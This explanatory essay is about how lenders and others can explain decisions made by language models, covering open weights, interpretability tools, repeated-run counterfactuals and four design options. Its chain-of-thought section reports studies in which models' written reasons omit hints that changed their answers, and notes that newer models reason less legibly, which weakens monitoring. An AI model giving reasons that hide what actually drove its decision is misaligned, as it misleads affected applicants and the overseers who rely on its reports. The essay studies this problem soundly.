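The loan applicant needs a true statement about her own file. Exact scores, training records and fraud limits add little to it, so the lender can avoid most of the conflict between explanation and confidentiality by leaving them out. The conflict is harder to avoid when the relevant evidence is about other people. A patient with a rare disease may want to know which earlier cases led a model to recommend against surgery. If there were only three, even a careful description could identify those patients. The hospital could let an independent doctor examine the cases for her, but she would then have to rely on the doctor's judgement of whether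 they resembled her own.

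## Explaining decisions made with language models

A lender could replace its formula with a large language model, give it each applicant's whole file, and instruct it to answer "grant" or "refuse" and state the reasons. The file might hold the application form, a credit report, three months of bank statements and a covering letter. The model has no fixed list of inputs, because anything in the text could affect the answer, including the applicant's name, her spelling and the order of the documents. Nobody can find the reason for a decision by inspecting the model's billions of parameters. But unlike a network that only produces a score, the model can write a plausible refusal letter, so the lender may assume that the letter explains the decision.

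### What open weights disclose

Developers of open-weight models publish every parameter for anyone to download. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested twelve such models. The largest, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, has 685 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each word or part of a word. The selection changes with the text, so someone with the full list wouldn't even know which parameters contributed to a refusal.

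The research institute AI2 publishes the parameters, training data and code for its OLMo models. A bank that used one of these models could truthfully tell a refused applicant that every parameter was public. She still wouldn't learn that a missed payment had counted against her, because AI2's release contains neither her file nor the bank's instructions to the model.

Open weights help an auditor because she can keep an exact copy of the model and rerun the case years later, whereas a company that rents out a model over the internet can change or retire it.

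### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that this helps because a model can do only a limited amount of computation at once, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back as input for the next step. The model uses these written steps to reach difficult answers, which is some reason to believe them, but they aren't a complete record. To catch omissions, researchers add something to the prompt that changes the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it.

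Turpin and colleagues used this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions. In another version, the prompt included a user's guess at the answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the source of the bias, while the others argued for the wrong answer on its merits.

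In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on reasoning models. They added six types of hint to exam questions, such as an expert's supposed opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so an applicant shouldn't assume that a detailed letter gives the real reasons for a decision.

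Young used the same six types of hint on twelve open-weight models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. In 10,276 runs, the model switched to the wrong answer the hint suggested. Another language model classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Size alone didn't explain the differences, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

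The type of hint mattered a great deal:

| What the hint told the model | How often the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had given this answer before | 35.5% |
| A professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contained this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody had obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The first two rows are the most worrying for a lender because loan files contain similar information. A note that the bank refused this customer last year, or that the branch manager has doubts about her, could affect the model's answer without appearing in the reasons it gives.

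The overall rate is much higher than in 2025, but that doesn't show that models have become more honest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the gap to his more explicit hints, a broader standard for what counted as acknowledgement, and possible changes to the model since the earlier test. Classifying his data a second way raised the average from 69.7% to 82.6%. A supplier who advertises a single "faithfulness rate" should therefore have to say how it was measured and on what kind of case.

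The applicant would also probably see only the model's final answer, which is less reliable than its reasoning. Young searched for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and never in an answer. The keyword search is crude, and a refusal letter would have more room for such details than a short answer to an exam question, but a lender that passes on only the final answer still discards better evidence of what influenced the decision.

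A model's written reasoning is useful even if it is incomplete. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can help people monitor a model without mirroring everything inside it. If the reasoning on a loan file includes a remark that the applicant's surname sounds foreign, the lender has good grounds to investigate, but the lender learns very little if no such remark appears. Developers can also test whether the reasoning affects the decision. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them and reworded them, and found that the effect on the answer varied a lot from task to task. If the model refuses the loan even after someone has replaced its reasoning with an argument for granting it, the original reasoning probably didn't produce the refusal.

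Newer models may make this harder. *Interpretability team priorities update*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (December 2026), reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to a press report that Hashim describes, Astra can repeat parts of its internal computation before it writes anything down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of each step is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. But a loan file isn't a hard problem in this sense. A strong model can probably decide to refuse a loan without writing out any reasoning, and if it can, the reasoning it does write need not match how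 it reached the decision.

### Hiring, loans and university admissions

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses tasks that are closer to decisions about people than exam questions with planted hints are. In its three tasks, a language model acts as a recruiter, a loan officer or an admissions officer. The loan task uses 2,500 synthetic applications. A program proposes features that might matter, rather than starting from a fixed list of suspected biases. It then creates pairs of applications that differ in one of these features, and looks for features that shift the decision but are mostly left out of the model's reasoning.

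To decide whether a shift is real, the researchers use a statistical test that ignores every pair with two identical decisions. Suppose 80 of the 2,500 pairs get different decisions, and in 60 of these the model refuses the application written in informal English and grants the formal one. If formality made no difference, the split should be close to 40 and 40, and a split of 60 to 20 would be very unlikely. Because the program tests many features, each must pass a stricter threshold than if it were tested alone. The features the method found across the three tasks included fluency in Spanish, proficiency in English and the formality of the writing.

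This is a better check for a lender than reading the model's reasons one at a time, because a single letter that doesn't mention writing style looks normal, and the omission only becomes visible across hundreds of pairs. But the method only finds tendencies, so the lender can't use it to tell a refused applicant whether her informal covering letter made the difference.

The results also apply only to the prompt the lender tested. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), which compares general language models with a purpose-built hiring model, warns that a slight change in a prompt's wording can drastically change the output and expose previously hidden biases. A lender that adds "be cautious" to its prompt should therefore repeat its tests.

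### Turning internal activity into text

Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a model without relying on what it writes. As a model processes an applicant's file, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which encode the information it has extracted from the text so far. Unlike the parameters, activations are specific to the applicant's case, but nobody can interpret them directly.

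One approach is to trace how groups of these numbers interact to produce an answer. In 2025, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reported that this took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of tens of words. A loan file contains thousands of words, so a lender couldn't do this for every refusal.

A newer approach translates activations into ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model together. The first receives an activation h and writes a short description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers, producing ĥ. Training rewards them for making the squared distance between h and ĥ small. The researchers score the result as

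fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect recovery scores 1. The trained systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions carry a good deal of what is in the activations, but not all of it.

The method has already helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers. They also tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. While the model was writing a couplet due to end in "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted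 both versions back into numbers, and pushed the model's activations in the direction of the difference. The rhyme changed about half the time.

The main weakness is that the descriptions contain false statements. For a passage about a royal dynasty, the tool may name a king who doesn't appear in the text. Training rewards descriptions from which the second model can recover the numbers, and naming the wrong king from the right dynasty may make that recovery only slightly worse than naming no king. More training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) points out that the rate of false claims doesn't fall as training goes on. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims by changing the method. They also tested whether the changed method can reveal that a hint misled a model, which is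 close to the lender's problem, but found that long training can make the tool worse at some of these tasks.

For the loan applicant, the tool might produce the description "borrower with several missed payments, high risk" when her file shows only one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for themes that recur across neighbouring words, and missed payments would be one. An auditor could use that theme as a lead, but the lender couldn't put the description in a letter because it misstates her record.

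*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a further objection in its title. Even a true description shows only that the model had represented the missed payment. The model had presumably represented her income and address too, and the description doesn't show which of these facts changed the answer. To find out, someone has to change a fact and run the model again.

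The researchers who know these tools best are cautious about them. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that his team has moved towards safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already uses tools that turn activations into text to monitor its models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier. If the tools aren't yet good enough for the companies that build the models, a bank shouldn't base its refusal letters on them. A bank that rents a closed model usually can't use them at all, because it has no access to the activations. Open weights are an advantage here,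 and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions of their tool for several open models.

### One file, a hundred runs

The lender can learn more from a simpler experiment. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so the same file can get different answers. Suppose the lender runs the applicant's file 100 times, and then runs edited versions of it 100 times each. The results are invented:

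| Version of the file | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original: 30,000 euros, one missed payment, two years at her address | 83 |
| Missed payment replaced with a payment on time | 12 |
| Income raised to 42,000 euros | 79 |
| Same facts, covering letter rewritten in formal English | 61 |

The missed payment raises the refusal rate by 71 percentage points, far more than the margin of error, which is about 10 points either way with 100 runs of each version. The difference for income is 4 points, which could easily be chance.

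Suppose that 50 of the 83 original refusals give low income as the main reason and 33 give the missed payment. All 83 are well written, and an applicant who earns 30,000 euros would probably believe either reason. But if she received one of the 50 refusals about income, she would look for a better-paid job, which would hardly have helped. None of the 83 refusals mentions her covering letter, although rewriting it lowered the refusal rate by 22 percentage points.

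The runs also show how arbitrary the decision was, since the model would have granted her the loan 17 times in 100 on the same file. If the lender had used the loan formula, it could truthfully tell her "we would have granted the loan without the missed payment", but with the language model it can say only that it very probably would have. Even without the missed payment, the model refused the loan 12 times in 100.

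A lender can make such a statement much more reliable by running each file several times and following the majority. With eleven runs, if the rates in the table hold, it will refuse the original file 99.5% of the time and grant the loan on the clean file 99.9% of the time. The lender could instead turn off the randomness, as Young did to make his tests repeatable. The applicant would then get the same answer every time, but this hides how close the decision was. The lender would have to look for instability in another way, such as by reordering the documents or rewording sentences that shouldn't matter.

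Editing a real file is harder than changing a 1 to a 0 in the loan formula, because the missed payment may appear in the credit report, as a bank charge on a statement, and in a covering letter that apologises for it. If the lender removes only the entry in the credit report, the letter still apologises for a payment the report no longer shows as missed, and the model may refuse the applicant because the documents don't agree. If the lender also deletes the apology, the letter becomes shorter and perhaps more confident, which could itself affect the decision. The lender should therefore prepare several edited versions and check that they give similar results.

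Running the file repeatedly won't tell the lender why one missed payment counts so heavily, or whether that is fair. The results also don't carry over to other applicants. A missed payment might make no difference for someone who earns 60,000 euros, and it might count more heavily in a file with a foreign surname. The lender would discover the effect of the surname only by changing both the surname and the payment record.

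### Four designs

A developer who wants to use a language model for loans has at least four options, and can combine them. They differ in what happens if the applicant's missed payment is a clerical error:

| Design | What happens to the error |
|---|---|
| The model extracts facts and the loan formula decides | She sees "missed payments: 1", corrects it, and gets a score of 0.85 and the loan |
| The model decides and the lender logs everything | The log shows that the model read the false entry, but not that the entry mattered |
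| The model decides and the lender reruns the file with one fact changed | The letter names the missed payment, so she knows which record to check |
| A person decides and gives the reasons | She learns of the error if the person relied on it and writes that down |

**Extraction with an interpretable rule.** The model reads the file and fills in three fields, and the formula uses them to make the decision. Nobody knows exactly how the model found the missed payment in the bank statements, but the applicant doesn't need to know, because she can check whether the field is right. Young describes a similar method by Lyu and colleagues, in which a model translates a question into computer code and an ordinary program runs the code to get the answer, so the code is what produced it. Neither method works for questions that can't be translated into fields or code, such as whether a baker's plan for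 a second shop is sound.

If the model extracts each of the three fields correctly 98% of the time and the errors are independent, about 6 files in 100 will contain at least one mistake. The lender should therefore show every applicant the extracted facts, and the sentence or entry each one came from, before it decides. It should also be careful about what counts as a fact. If a developer adds a field called "reliability, 1 to 10" and lets the model fill it in, the model is making the decision again, even though the formula is still readable.

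**Logging.** A lender should keep the full text the model read, the instructions, the settings, the exact model version, the complete output and the final decision. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call for an auditable chain from the source data to the action and its effects, and they insist on recording a model's output separately from the decision someone bases on it. Separate records would show, for example, whether Ms Weber overruled the model. The lender needs the exact version because the supplier of a rented model may have updated it under the same name. Logs don't contain the reason for a decision, but they are needed to check any reason the lender gives.

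Before sending the letter, the lender tests a counterfactual explanation by changing one fact in the file and rerunning the model. The lender uses the model's own account only as a source of reasons to test. In the example, the letter about low income would fail this test and the letter about the missed payment would pass. Testing three possible reasons takes 44 runs per refusal, eleven for the original file and eleven for each edited version, which is practical for a loan but perhaps not for sorting thousands of job applications. The method works best when a few separate facts largely determine the decision. If the model reacts to the general impression a file makes, removing any one fact may not change the decision, and the lender will have no reason to give.

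**A human decision.** Ms Weber reads the file, decides, and writes down her reasons, while the model only summarises documents or points out passages. This suits cases like the baker's, where no formula would do. It fails if she reads the model's recommendation first and then looks for reasons to agree, which is easy when the recommendation comes with a fluent explanation. The summary can also steer her by leaving out facts. She should see the original documents, and record her decision before she sees any recommendation. If she does take the model's output into account, the letter should mention its role, as Article 86 of the AI Act would require once the credit-scoring rules apply.

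A lender can check whether a loan officer is making the decisions herself by including some files with a wrong recommendation from the model. If she agrees with nearly all of those recommendations, her reasons describe only what she thought after the recommendation had already determined the outcome, and the lender should treat the decisions as automated.
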